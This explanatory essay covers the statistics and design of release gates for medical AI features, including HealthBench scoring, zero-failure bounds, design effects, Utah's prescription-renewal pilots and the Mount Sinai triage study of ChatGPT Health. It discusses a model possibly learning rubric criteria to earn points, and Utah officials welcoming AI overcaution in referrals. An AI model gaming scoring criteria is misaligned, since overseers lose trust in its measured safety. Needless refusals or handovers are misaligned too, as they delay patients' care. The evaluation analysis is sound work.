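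Testing one reply per question can miss a model's occasional bad answer. HealthBench therefore also has a worst-of-several-runs score, for which testers collect several replies to each question, keep the lowest score for each question, and average those scores across all questions. If a model gave Reply A three times and Reply B once, its average would be 0.475 and its worst score 0.10. The worst score is more relevant to the man with the tight chest because he will probably ask only once.

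### Scores on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, tests the answers models give to clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations written by physicians, covering 26 specialties. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks came from red-teaming by doctors, and that OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A moderate score therefore doesn't mean that a model fails ordinary questions at the same rate.

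At its launch, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The gap may partly reflect how the test awards points. A doctor who gives a colleague a brief answer leaves out things the colleague already knows, and loses points for each one that appears in the criteria.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from September 2026. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. OpenAI also tested competitors' models. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5.

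These percentages are shares of the available points, not of questions answered safely. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of effort, and ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer interface. It says the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT is slightly different. An OpenAI model graded every answer, which could favour models that write in a similar style, although Fable 5 still beat GPT-5.6 Sol.

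For a release gate, how closely the test matches the intended use matters more than how models rank on it. When OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to the public, it pointed out that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. But that benchmark consists of clinicians' questions, while the feature lets members of the public ask about their own medical records. Physicians also "extensively tested" the feature with connected health data before release, which is closer to the intended use, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the results.

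### When the same experts shape training and test

A model can do well on a test because it has learned the examiners' preferences. At Hippocratic AI, the nurses who ranked the model's replies came from the same pool as those who had produced the training conversations. Care-management nurses helped write both the survey and the tests of individual skills, and the company drew some test cases from the same kind of role-play it used for training. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, whose network of physicians reviews model outputs, identifies failures and develops the evaluation criteria.

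There is a reasonable case for training and testing an agent against the same standard. Nurses know what a good nursing call sounds like, so their standard can serve for both, just as driving instructors and examiners work from the same rules. If the test uses new calls or questions, a model can't pass by memorising the ones used in training.

However, new questions don't help with a blind spot that the experts share. If the nurses who trained the agent all overlooked a drug interaction, nurses with the same background may give the agent full marks when it overlooks the interaction too. Finding such an error requires a source that had no part in the training.

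*Position* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to compare the criteria in HealthBench Professional with the relevant medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had direct support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. After allowing for errors in its own method, the paper estimates that at least 86% are supported. This is fairly reassuring about the existing criteria, and a physician who departs from a guideline may have a good reason. However, the comparison can't identify criteria that the physicians forgot to write.

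Another problem with published tests is that developers can train towards the marking scheme. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a healthcare model built from the general-purpose model Kimi-K2.6, which scored 0.503 on HealthBench Professional. Kimi-K2.6 lost most of its points by leaving out things the criteria required. Picking the best of several attempts would not have helped much, because its usual answers were close to its best ones. The developers trained it on examples organised around such criteria, and the final version scored 0.662.

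That is higher than OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, although the two teams may have run and scored the test differently. Cura 1T may have become more thorough in a way that helps patients, or it may have learned to include whatever earns points. The benchmark can't show which happened. Results on cases the developers had never seen, scored with criteria from other physicians, would be better evidence. But if those cases were kept secret, outsiders couldn't check the criteria the way *Position* did.

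### What an average can hide

Suppose a test has 95 routine questions and 5 emergencies. One model scores 0.60 on both kinds. Another scores 0.66 on the routine questions and 0.10 on the emergencies, so its average is 0.63. A gate based only on the average would rank the second model higher, even though that model gives dangerous advice in emergencies, when people most need good advice.

Polaris gave only correct advice in almost 97% of test calls in 2024, but it missed 18% of excessive over-the-counter doses in a separate test of its ability to spot them. Anyone deciding whether Polaris may discuss painkillers with kidney patients needs the second figure.

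*Cura 1T* describes a training round that raised the model's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601, and its score on a set of especially hard HealthBench cases from 0.222 to 0.332. But among the cases that got worse, scores fell by 0.252 on the first set and by 0.508 on the second, and the developers undid the whole round. Any change makes some answers worse, so if they picked out those cases because the scores had dropped, a fall was certain. Still, a fall of half the scale on the hard cases is large enough to justify investigating. The developers cleaned up the training examples, shortened the training and tried again, and the model reached 0.634 and 0.372.

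Developers do not have to use averages alone. HealthBench's themes let them examine emergency referrals separately, and its penalties lower the score for dangerous advice. But once a developer divides 525 tasks by specialty, language or type of patient, the groups become small, and a few unlucky answers can make a safe model look dangerous. A developer who cares about one group has to collect more cases for it, as Hippocratic AI did when it tested overdoses separately.

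Another remedy is to stop giving partial credit. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test in which an agent works through 100 cases in a simulated medical-record system, retrieving information, taking actions and documenting them. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a case to get credit for it. An agent that writes an excellent note but orders the wrong drug gets no credit for that case. This scoring suits tasks in which one wrong step can harm the patient, but it penalizes a missing line in the notes as severely as a wrong drug unless the checkpoint writers leave out minor requirements.

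## How the pass mark is set

Even with a strict scoring rule, someone has to choose how many cases a system must get right, decide what that number applies to, and run enough tests to distinguish a system that meets it from one that passed by luck.

### Four kinds of pass mark

An absolute limit is a maximum failure rate, such as one harmful error in 100 refill calls. It is easy to understand and needs no comparison group, but somebody has to justify the number. One error in 100 might be fine for appointment reminders but would be terrible for insulin doses.

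A developer can instead allow the agent to be worse than a nurse, or the service patients use now, by no more than a stated margin. This bases the pass mark on existing care, but the testers then have to measure the nurses or the service too.

Another option is to require each version to beat the previous one. This takes little extra work because the earlier results already exist, but both versions may be bad. *CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports its results as a similar comparison. Its agent for analysing advertising data scored 9.6 percentage points higher overall than a similar agent that receives a full description of the database with every request. The absolute scores are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the score rose from 50 to about 60 or from 89 to about 99.

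The overall score can also improve while another important measure gets worse. After the first stage of training, the Amazon agent scored 2.6 points above the baseline overall but 1.4 points below it on consistency between repeated runs. A gate based only on the overall score would have passed that version. Kolekar and colleagues therefore sort failures by type. Code that fails to run or a wrong answer blocks release, while failing to keep track of what the user asked for earlier in a conversation leads to further review and training.

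The last option is to set a hard limit on severe errors in addition to an average score. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for agents in high-risk work. The developer first caps catastrophic events and breaches of fixed rules, and sets a minimum for how much of the agent's activity the logs must capture. It then tries to improve the success rate, speed and cost without breaking those limits.

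### What a test without failures shows

Suppose testers make 300 calls to the refill line and the agent makes no harmful errors. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that makes one harmful error per 1,000 calls on average would get through 300 calls without one about three times in four.

When a test has no failures, statisticians can use a simple method called the rule of three, because the usual formula for a margin of error would give a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the approximation behind the usual formula for any language-model test with fewer than a few hundred cases.

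Let p be the agent's true failure rate. If the calls are independent, the chance that one call goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n calls go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

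If the agent makes 300 calls without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If it failed more often than that, more than 95% of such tests would have caught at least one failure. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 calls are too few to show that. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 calls without a failure, and a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000. For the same reason, it takes many miles of driving to prove that an automated car rarely kills anyone.

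The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. When a treatment has no reported harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. On the refill line, a tester who hangs up when the agent says the renewal has gone through won't find out if the agent sent the pharmacy the wrong strength.

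A zero-failure rule can also reject good systems. An agent that fails once in 500 calls is five times better than a 1% limit requires, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 calls. The clinic could allow one failure and make the test longer. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so 475 calls, 175 more than before, would support the same 1% limit. This agent would then pass about 75% of the time instead of 55%.

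### Calls that resemble each other

Testers rarely write 300 separate scenarios. They might write 30, including one where a caller mentions chest pain in passing, and run each ten times with small changes. If the agent misses the chest pain in one call, it will probably miss it in several of the other nine, so those nine calls add less information than nine new scenarios would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out the same problem in common language-model tests, some of which ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. A group of related answers can count as anything from a single observation, if they always succeed or fail together, to one observation per answer, if their results are independent.

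Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula of the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per scenario and ρ is the correlation between calls within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ten calls per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 calls therefore count as 300 ÷ 3.7, or about 81, independent calls, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/81, or about 3.7%. A clinic that ignored the correlation would believe it had shown a failure rate below 1%.

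Running more calls on the same scenarios barely lowers the bound. If the testers ran each scenario 100 times, the 3,000 calls would give as much information as about 98 independent ones, and the bound would still be 3.1%. If they instead divided the original 300 calls among 100 scenarios, with three calls each, the bound would be 1.6%. Writing new scenarios takes more work than repeating old ones, and a developer who reports only the number of calls gets no credit for that work.

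A test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the figure of 0.3 has to come from somewhere else. Testers can estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or try several values and see how much the bound changes. They should also treat the corrected figure as rough, because the refill test has only 30 groups, and *GYROval* reports that the standard corrections for clustering tend to understate the uncertainty with fewer than about 50.

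### Trying again until it passes

Rerunning a failed test raises an agent's chance of passing even if the agent has not changed. If a test allows no failures in 100 calls, an agent that fails 1% of calls passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the developer may try three times and needs only one pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. With ten attempts, it is 99%.

Testing several builds and releasing the one that passes has much the same effect as retrying a failed test. If the builds are about equally good, luck mostly determines which one passes.

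The simplest remedy is to count every attempt. An agent that failed once in its first 100 calls and not at all in the next 100 has failed once in 200, and the developer should report that. If the developer wants to allow three attempts, it can make each one longer, so that it is harder to pass by luck. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, each attempt would require about 410 calls without a failure instead of 300. An agent that fails 1% of the time would then have about a 5% chance of passing at least one of the three attempts.

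A developer who has repaired the agent after a failure has a better case for starting the test over, since the old results came from a different system. But the new test needs new calls. The developer may have fixed only how the agent handles the calls that failed, and reusing the old calls would show little except that those repairs worked.

### No worse than a nurse

To compare the agent with nurses, a clinic could send callers to one or the other at random and have reviewers check every call. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the agent is worse than the nurses by at least the margin, and the agent passes only if the results make that implausible. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test would probably find none even if the agent were much worse.

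Suppose that nurses and agent both make errors in 2% of calls, and that the clinic would accept an agent up to one percentage point worse. It wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that is a full point worse, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing one that is as good as the nurses. The number of calls it needs in each group is:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

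The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results in the two groups vary by chance, and 0.01 is the margin. The clinic therefore needs about 4,800 calls in total. Halving the margin to half a point would require four times as many calls. Doubling it to two points would require a quarter as many, but would let through an agent that makes twice as many errors as the nurses.

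An agent that is better than the nurses can pass with fewer calls. If its true error rate were 1%, about 460 calls per group would give the same power. The clinic could also reduce the number of calls by testing the nurses and the agent on the same simulated patients, since both tend to have trouble with the same ones. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, has a setting for this shared difficulty in its sample-size calculation.

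Choosing the margin requires judgment. For a clinic that handles 10,000 refill calls a year, a margin of one percentage point means accepting up to 100 more errors. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the errors are and what patients get in return, such as an answer at midnight. The margin also shouldn't reset with each update. If every version may be one point worse than the last, five updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 7% without any of them failing.

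Drug researchers use both absolute bounds and comparisons. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, so that finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they also followed a similar number of patients who did not receive the drug. The refill line needs a comparison for the same reason if nurses are also expected to make some errors.

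### Choosing what to compare with

The existing service can take several forms. In Utah, critics of the Doctronic pilot objected that the system renews prescriptions from pharmacy records without seeing the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that many human prescribers don't see it either. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from their own records, telehealth doctors often lack the patient's history, and covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with limited review. The office concluded that the system's information is "comparable to, rather than substantially worse than" that of several existing services. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, without making this a condition.

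The memorandum also contains the best objections to its own argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Long-term illness, which the pilot covers, is also where a missing record matters most. The office's answer relies partly on the list of permitted drugs, which leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the office compares how much information each prescriber has, not how many mistakes each makes, and it sets no margin. It also concedes that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. The memorandum's argument is a fair one against holding the system to an ideal that few doctors meet, but it can't show that the system is no worse than doctors are.

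The office also counts the harm to patients who stop taking their medicine because they can't get a renewal. Someone without a doctor may otherwise get no refill at all, so a system somewhat worse than a careful physician could still help. That reasoning doesn't apply to a patient whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription the same afternoon.

### Severe errors

A failure rate counts a misspelt name and a missed heart attack equally. Severity weighting gives worse errors more points. Suppose a clinic counts a minor error as 1 point and a severe one as 100. Over 300 calls, Agent A makes twelve minor errors, and Agent B makes two minor errors and one severe one. Agent B makes fewer errors but gets 102 points, against 12 for Agent A. HealthBench does something similar within a single answer by penalising dangerous advice.

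The weights are a judgement about how many minor errors equal one severe error. Under this scheme, an agent could make up for a missed heart attack by avoiding 100 minor errors. A hard limit on severe errors prevents this, so a clinic may want to weight ordinary errors and set a separate limit for severe ones.

Doctronic grades its disagreements with physicians by medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that these disagreements ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The grades are more informative than an agreement rate alone, but Doctronic did the analysis itself, and its agreement with the state doesn't set a limit for each grade.

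Qi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the catastrophic event rate should be below 0.1% on a set of high-risk scenarios. They say many teams use limits of this kind, but cite no evidence for the figure. To support a claim that its feature meets this limit, a developer needs 3,000 independent runs without a catastrophe. If it ran each scenario ten times, and runs of the same scenario had the correlation of 0.3 used above, it would need about 11,100 runs from 1,110 scenarios. A team that has adopted this limit and tested 200 scenarios can't know whether its feature meets the limit.

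The rate also depends on what the team counts. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of its steps will break one in about 3% of 30-step tasks. Qi and colleagues recommend counting violations per step to find the fault, and severe harm per task to decide on release. They also propose a requirement that small teams can meet, though it protects only against known problems: a new version must not fail any of the most serious scenarios that earlier versions handled correctly.

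An agent could meet any limit on severe errors by handing every call to a nurse, so the gate also needs a minimum for useful work or a limit on unnecessary handovers. Utah's officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system like Doctronic's and said they were in no rush to reduce it, according to TechTarget. That makes sense while physicians are reviewing every case anyway. Once they stop, each needless referral would take up a physician's time and delay a patient's medicine.

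### Limits for subgroups

The people at greatest risk are often a small part of the test, which makes the evidence about them weaker. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* reports no device-related harm in 190 placements in very ill hospital patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at 1.6%. There was also no harm in the 47 placements in patients with few platelets, who bleed easily and for whom a small injury could be most serious, but the smaller number of placements raises the bound to 6.4%.

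The refill line would have the same problem. If 45 of the 300 test callers are over 80 and the agent handles all of them correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be almost 7%. To show a rate below 1% in each of five age groups, the clinic would need 300 independent calls from each group, or 1,500 in total. It could accept a looser limit for low-risk groups, but it should then say so openly.

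Sources disagree on how Utah handles this for different drugs. Doctronic's contract sets the first phase at 250 patients, but Fortune (2026) reports it as the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it similarly. The bound for a category is 1.2% after 250 clean renewals in it, but 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug, too few to tell whether the system was safe with blood thinners in particular. The contract is the better evidence of what the state requires, though Doctronic may be doing more than it has to.

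The memorandum from Utah's AI office proposes changing the conditions of use for the riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. These precautions are sensible for a drug with too few cases to test separately, but they don't replace evidence that the system asks the questions properly and understands the answers.

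Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that some results will be wrong by chance. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent subgroup tests by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A developer that requires a pass in every subgroup will hold back many good systems, though it won't let through more bad ones. If the developer instead opens the feature to whichever subgroups pass, each test is another chance for the feature to reach a subgroup it is unsafe for, so the developer should make each test stricter. The program described in *evalci* makes this kind of correction when comparing models, and it accounts for every comparison, including those a developer might prefer not to report.

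### Fixing the rules before the test

All these calculations assume that the results didn't influence the rules. Suppose the refill agent makes three errors in 300 calls, against a limit of two. Someone listens to the recordings and decides that one caller was impossible to understand, so that call shouldn't count. That may be true, but nobody checked the 297 successful calls for ones that were too easy, so the correction can only help the agent.

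Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, say that AI audits, as in other industries, should compare a system's behaviour with standards set in advance. For a release gate, the team should write down the following before the first call:

- what counts as a failure, how severe it is, and who decides,
- which calls it will exclude, and for what reasons,
- how many calls and scenarios it will use, and how many attempts it will allow,
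- the limit or margin for the whole test and for each subgroup.

Hippocratic AI excluded testers whose first calls were too short. That decision is easier to accept if the company chose the cut-off before it saw those testers' ratings.

Testers will sometimes discover a new harm, and they shouldn't ignore it just because it isn't on the list. The team can add it and apply the stricter rule at once. If the team wants to relax a rule, it should run a new test on new calls, because it already knows that the feature would have passed the old test under the relaxed rule.

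### Which published gates give a number

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set a numerical pass mark for Legion, another company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Other published gates mostly specify what testers must do and leave someone to judge whether the results are good enough.

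| Gate | What the published terms specify | Numerical result required |
|---|---|---|
| Legion in Utah | Physician review of requests in two stages | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Doctronic in Utah | Number of patients and measures to report | None |
| Hippocratic AI's calling agents | Number of nurses and physicians who test | None beyond a checklist of critical items |
| Maiorano's marketing assistant | Five measures | A number for each |
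| Amazon's analytics agent | Which failures block release | None published |
| Health in ChatGPT | Testing by physicians | None in the launch announcement |

The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are a different matter, because they limit dangerous abilities and don't measure how well a feature works.

Legion's first stage requires more than 98% agreement with physicians, so it allows at most four disagreements in 250. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing, and one they would disagree with only 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing. The second stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and a system with a 3% rate would almost certainly fail it. This stage provides stronger evidence, but only after patients may have received their medicine.

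Doctronic's 91% would have failed the 98% mark in Legion's first stage, and so would the 97% that at least one of two physicians approved. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the physicians who didn't agree had asked for more information, and that in most of these cases a second physician disagreed with the request. If Legion's reviewers were equally cautious, its system could fail without making any errors. Legion's drugs and reviewers may also differ from Doctronic's, so the two percentages don't show which system is safer.

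The pass mark could be based on how often physicians disagree with each other on the same cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* already asks companies in its programme to publish this baseline beside the system's disagreement rate. They should also publish the date of each move to a new phase and the benchmark results that triggered it. If a pilot's contract has no pass mark, this would show the public what result the state considered good enough, but only after the state had accepted it.

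## Whether a pass predicts behaviour in use

Physicians judge Legion's system on requests from real patients. Most developers instead test a feature on invented cases before release and assume it will behave the same way in public use. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI now calls Health in ChatGPT, is useful for checking that assumption because outside researchers tested it within days of launch and a second group then examined their test.

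### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026 and put everyone else on a waitlist. The early group excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI planned to open it to all users on the web and iPhones "in the coming weeks" (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

According to the announcement, more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs more than 600,000 times over two years, and OpenAI had evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that OpenAI had also worked with physicians to develop and run evaluations of ChatGPT Health itself. The announcement gives no results from any of this testing, so readers can't tell how often the product gave dangerous advice or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

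OpenAI also left unclear whether the product was intended for triage. It ruled out diagnosis and treatment, but said physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage. Someone who is wheezing at midnight and asks whether to wait until morning needs a decision from the product, even if it is not meant to diagnose.

### The Mount Sinai study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested those decisions between 9 and 11 January. Most of them work at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February, under the title *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

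The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests or oxygen levels. They ran each of the 60 vignettes (short written cases) under 16 conditions, which combined four two-way choices. The patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, did or did not mention an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance, and did or did not repeat another person's opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This gave 960 responses.

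Each prompt required a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms,
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks,
- C: get medical attention in the next 24 to 48 hours,
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately.

Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines and their own judgement to choose the right answers, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring letters for the other half.

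On the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of responses to semi-urgent cases and 77% of those to urgent ones, but in only 48% of those to emergencies and 35% of those to cases that patients could manage at home. In the other 52% of emergency responses (33 of 64), it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The errors on mild cases were less worrying, because it mostly suggested an unnecessary appointment and never recommended the emergency department.

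ChatGPT Health reliably recognised textbook emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the body's main artery, and it recommended the emergency department every time. On the vignettes with two acceptable answers, only 3 of 480 responses were less urgent than the physicians considered safe. But where the physicians accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose C 73% of the time.

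In borderline cases, the recommendation also changed more often when another person's opinion was included (13% of cases, against 3% without it). Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, although the paper's abstract emphasises these. The patient's race and sex had no statistically significant effect. However, the results can't rule out a serious racial difference, because they were compatible with under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common for Black patients.

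### A safeguard that depended on irrelevant details

The researchers also tested a banner that offers the number of a US suicide and crisis line. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about patients with suicidal thoughts, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. It was less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for a patient who had not, when it should have been more reliable.

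In one scenario, a 27-year-old man says he has thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

A developer whose release gate tested only the first version would have recorded a perfect result. ChatGPT Health exists largely to bring medical test results into conversations, so the version that failed was closer to the product's intended use. Testing the safeguard in ordinary ChatGPT, without connected records, might also have missed the problem.

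### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 52% figure attracted most of the attention, but it comes from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic and the patient can deteriorate quickly. The average describes neither condition well, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma cases in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis cases in 5 of 32.

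The 64 responses also provide much less information than 64 separate cases would. Grouping the published counts by vignette gives a correlation of about 0.6 between responses to the same vignette. With 16 responses per vignette, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6, or about 10, so the 64 responses are equivalent to about six independent ones. The correlation is itself a rough estimate because there are only four vignettes, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss.

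The asthma result is still concerning. In its explanation for one response, ChatGPT Health noted that raised carbon dioxide was an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but gave this too little weight and pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences. A gate that checked only whether the model mentioned the warning sign would have passed this response.

### How OpenAI answered

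OpenAI did not dispute the counts, but a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. Pulse reports that the company also welcomed independent research. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that OpenAI would keep access limited while it worked on safety before a wider release.

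The number of people the failure could have harmed depends on how many had access to the feature. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes about 40 million daily users to ChatGPT Health, but Healthcare Dive gives that figure for people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT. Presumably far fewer had access to the gated feature. The study did not test how ordinary ChatGPT would have answered the same questions.

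OpenAI's objection that the test was unrealistic is somewhat reasonable, since few patients ask for a single letter and a confidence percentage. But real conversations might not go better. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, because real patients leave out symptoms and rarely have lab results to hand. However, a patient might give better information after a follow-up question, which the prompt told the model not to ask. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

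### Changing the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried to measure how much of the error came from the exam-like prompt. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead. Their results therefore concern the testing method and can't show that ChatGPT Health triages accurately.

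The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. The models chose the right level of urgency in 64% of responses to the exam-like prompt, and in 70% when the message read like one from a patient and the model could answer freely. On an asthma case with identical clinical content in both formats, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Google models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

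The second study undermined the conclusion, in an early version of the paper, that the format and not the models' ability caused the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, in four formats. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the original facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. This time, the models scored 82% with the original prompt and 79% with a patient's wording and a free answer. They scored highest, 84%, with a patient's wording followed by an instruction to answer with one letter. Removing only the answer instructions from the original prompt made little difference overall.

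The format mattered much more on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses advised less than immediate emergency care. ChatGPT Health answered each vignette 16 times with the original prompt, and the six other models together answered each one 12 times per format. The table gives a range where the two language models that graded the free answers disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt (of 16) | Six other models, original prompt (of 12) | Six other models, patient's wording, free answer (of 12) | Six other models, patient's wording, one letter (of 12) |
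|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 | 0 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 6–9 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

If a gate allowed at most 20% under-triage on these vignettes, the six models together would pass with the original prompt, narrowly fail with a patient's wording and one-letter answers, and fail badly with free-form answers. The developer could decide the outcome by choosing the format, so it needs to fix the format in advance and make it resemble the product.

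The free answers are also hard to score. All the answers counted as under-triage fell into category C, but many included advice to get care that day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms got worse. The scale had no category for same-day care, so the graders put this advice in the same category as waiting up to 48 hours. Of all the free answers, 60% made the next step depend on information the model didn't have. A patient could check her blood sugar and reply, but the test ended after one message.

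Physicians also disagreed about the right answers. The physician who audited the grading did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But this was one physician judging a small sample that the researchers had deliberately filled with hard cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians had reached the opposite conclusion using published guidelines.

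These objections explain less about ChatGPT Health's results than about the free answers. ChatGPT Health chose the letter C itself, and the prompt stated what C meant, so no grader turned "go today" into "wait two days". With the same prompt, the six other models under-triaged far less often. Their asthma answers improved when they had measurements, while ChatGPT Health still under-triaged 13 of 16. This suggests the product had a weakness of its own, perhaps because it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

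Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that 52% is not the right comparison for their results, because they ran only one of the 16 conditions, with a white man who mentioned no obstacle and no outside opinion. In that condition, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four vignettes, or 25%. However, this figure makes the product look better than it should. On the asthma vignette with symptoms only, it chose emergency care in one of 16 responses, and that response happened to be in the condition they used. A single run per vignette is too little evidence to support either side.

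A gate should test the finished product, including its hidden instructions, because a pass for the bare model may not carry over to a product that adds different instructions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like an experienced frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 74% with free answers to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81% to 67%. The exact changes are uncertain because the new instruction also changed the answer categories and the researchers ran it only once.

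### The July release

OpenAI opened the revised feature to adults in the US on 23 July, more than six months after the limited launch. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which served free users, made "meaningful gains in recognizing when urgent care may be needed", and describes GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying users, as its strongest health model. The announcement does not mention the Mount Sinai study or give a triage error rate. It also does not explain why the wider release took months instead of weeks, so there is no good basis for attributing the delay to the study.

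By then the 52% was out of date because OpenAI had replaced the model, but the problem may have remained. Ramaswamy and colleagues had published all their prompts and collected the original responses in three days, so OpenAI could have repeated the test with little effort and reported the result. It would also have needed new vignettes about gradually worsening illness, since a later model may have learned the published ones during training.

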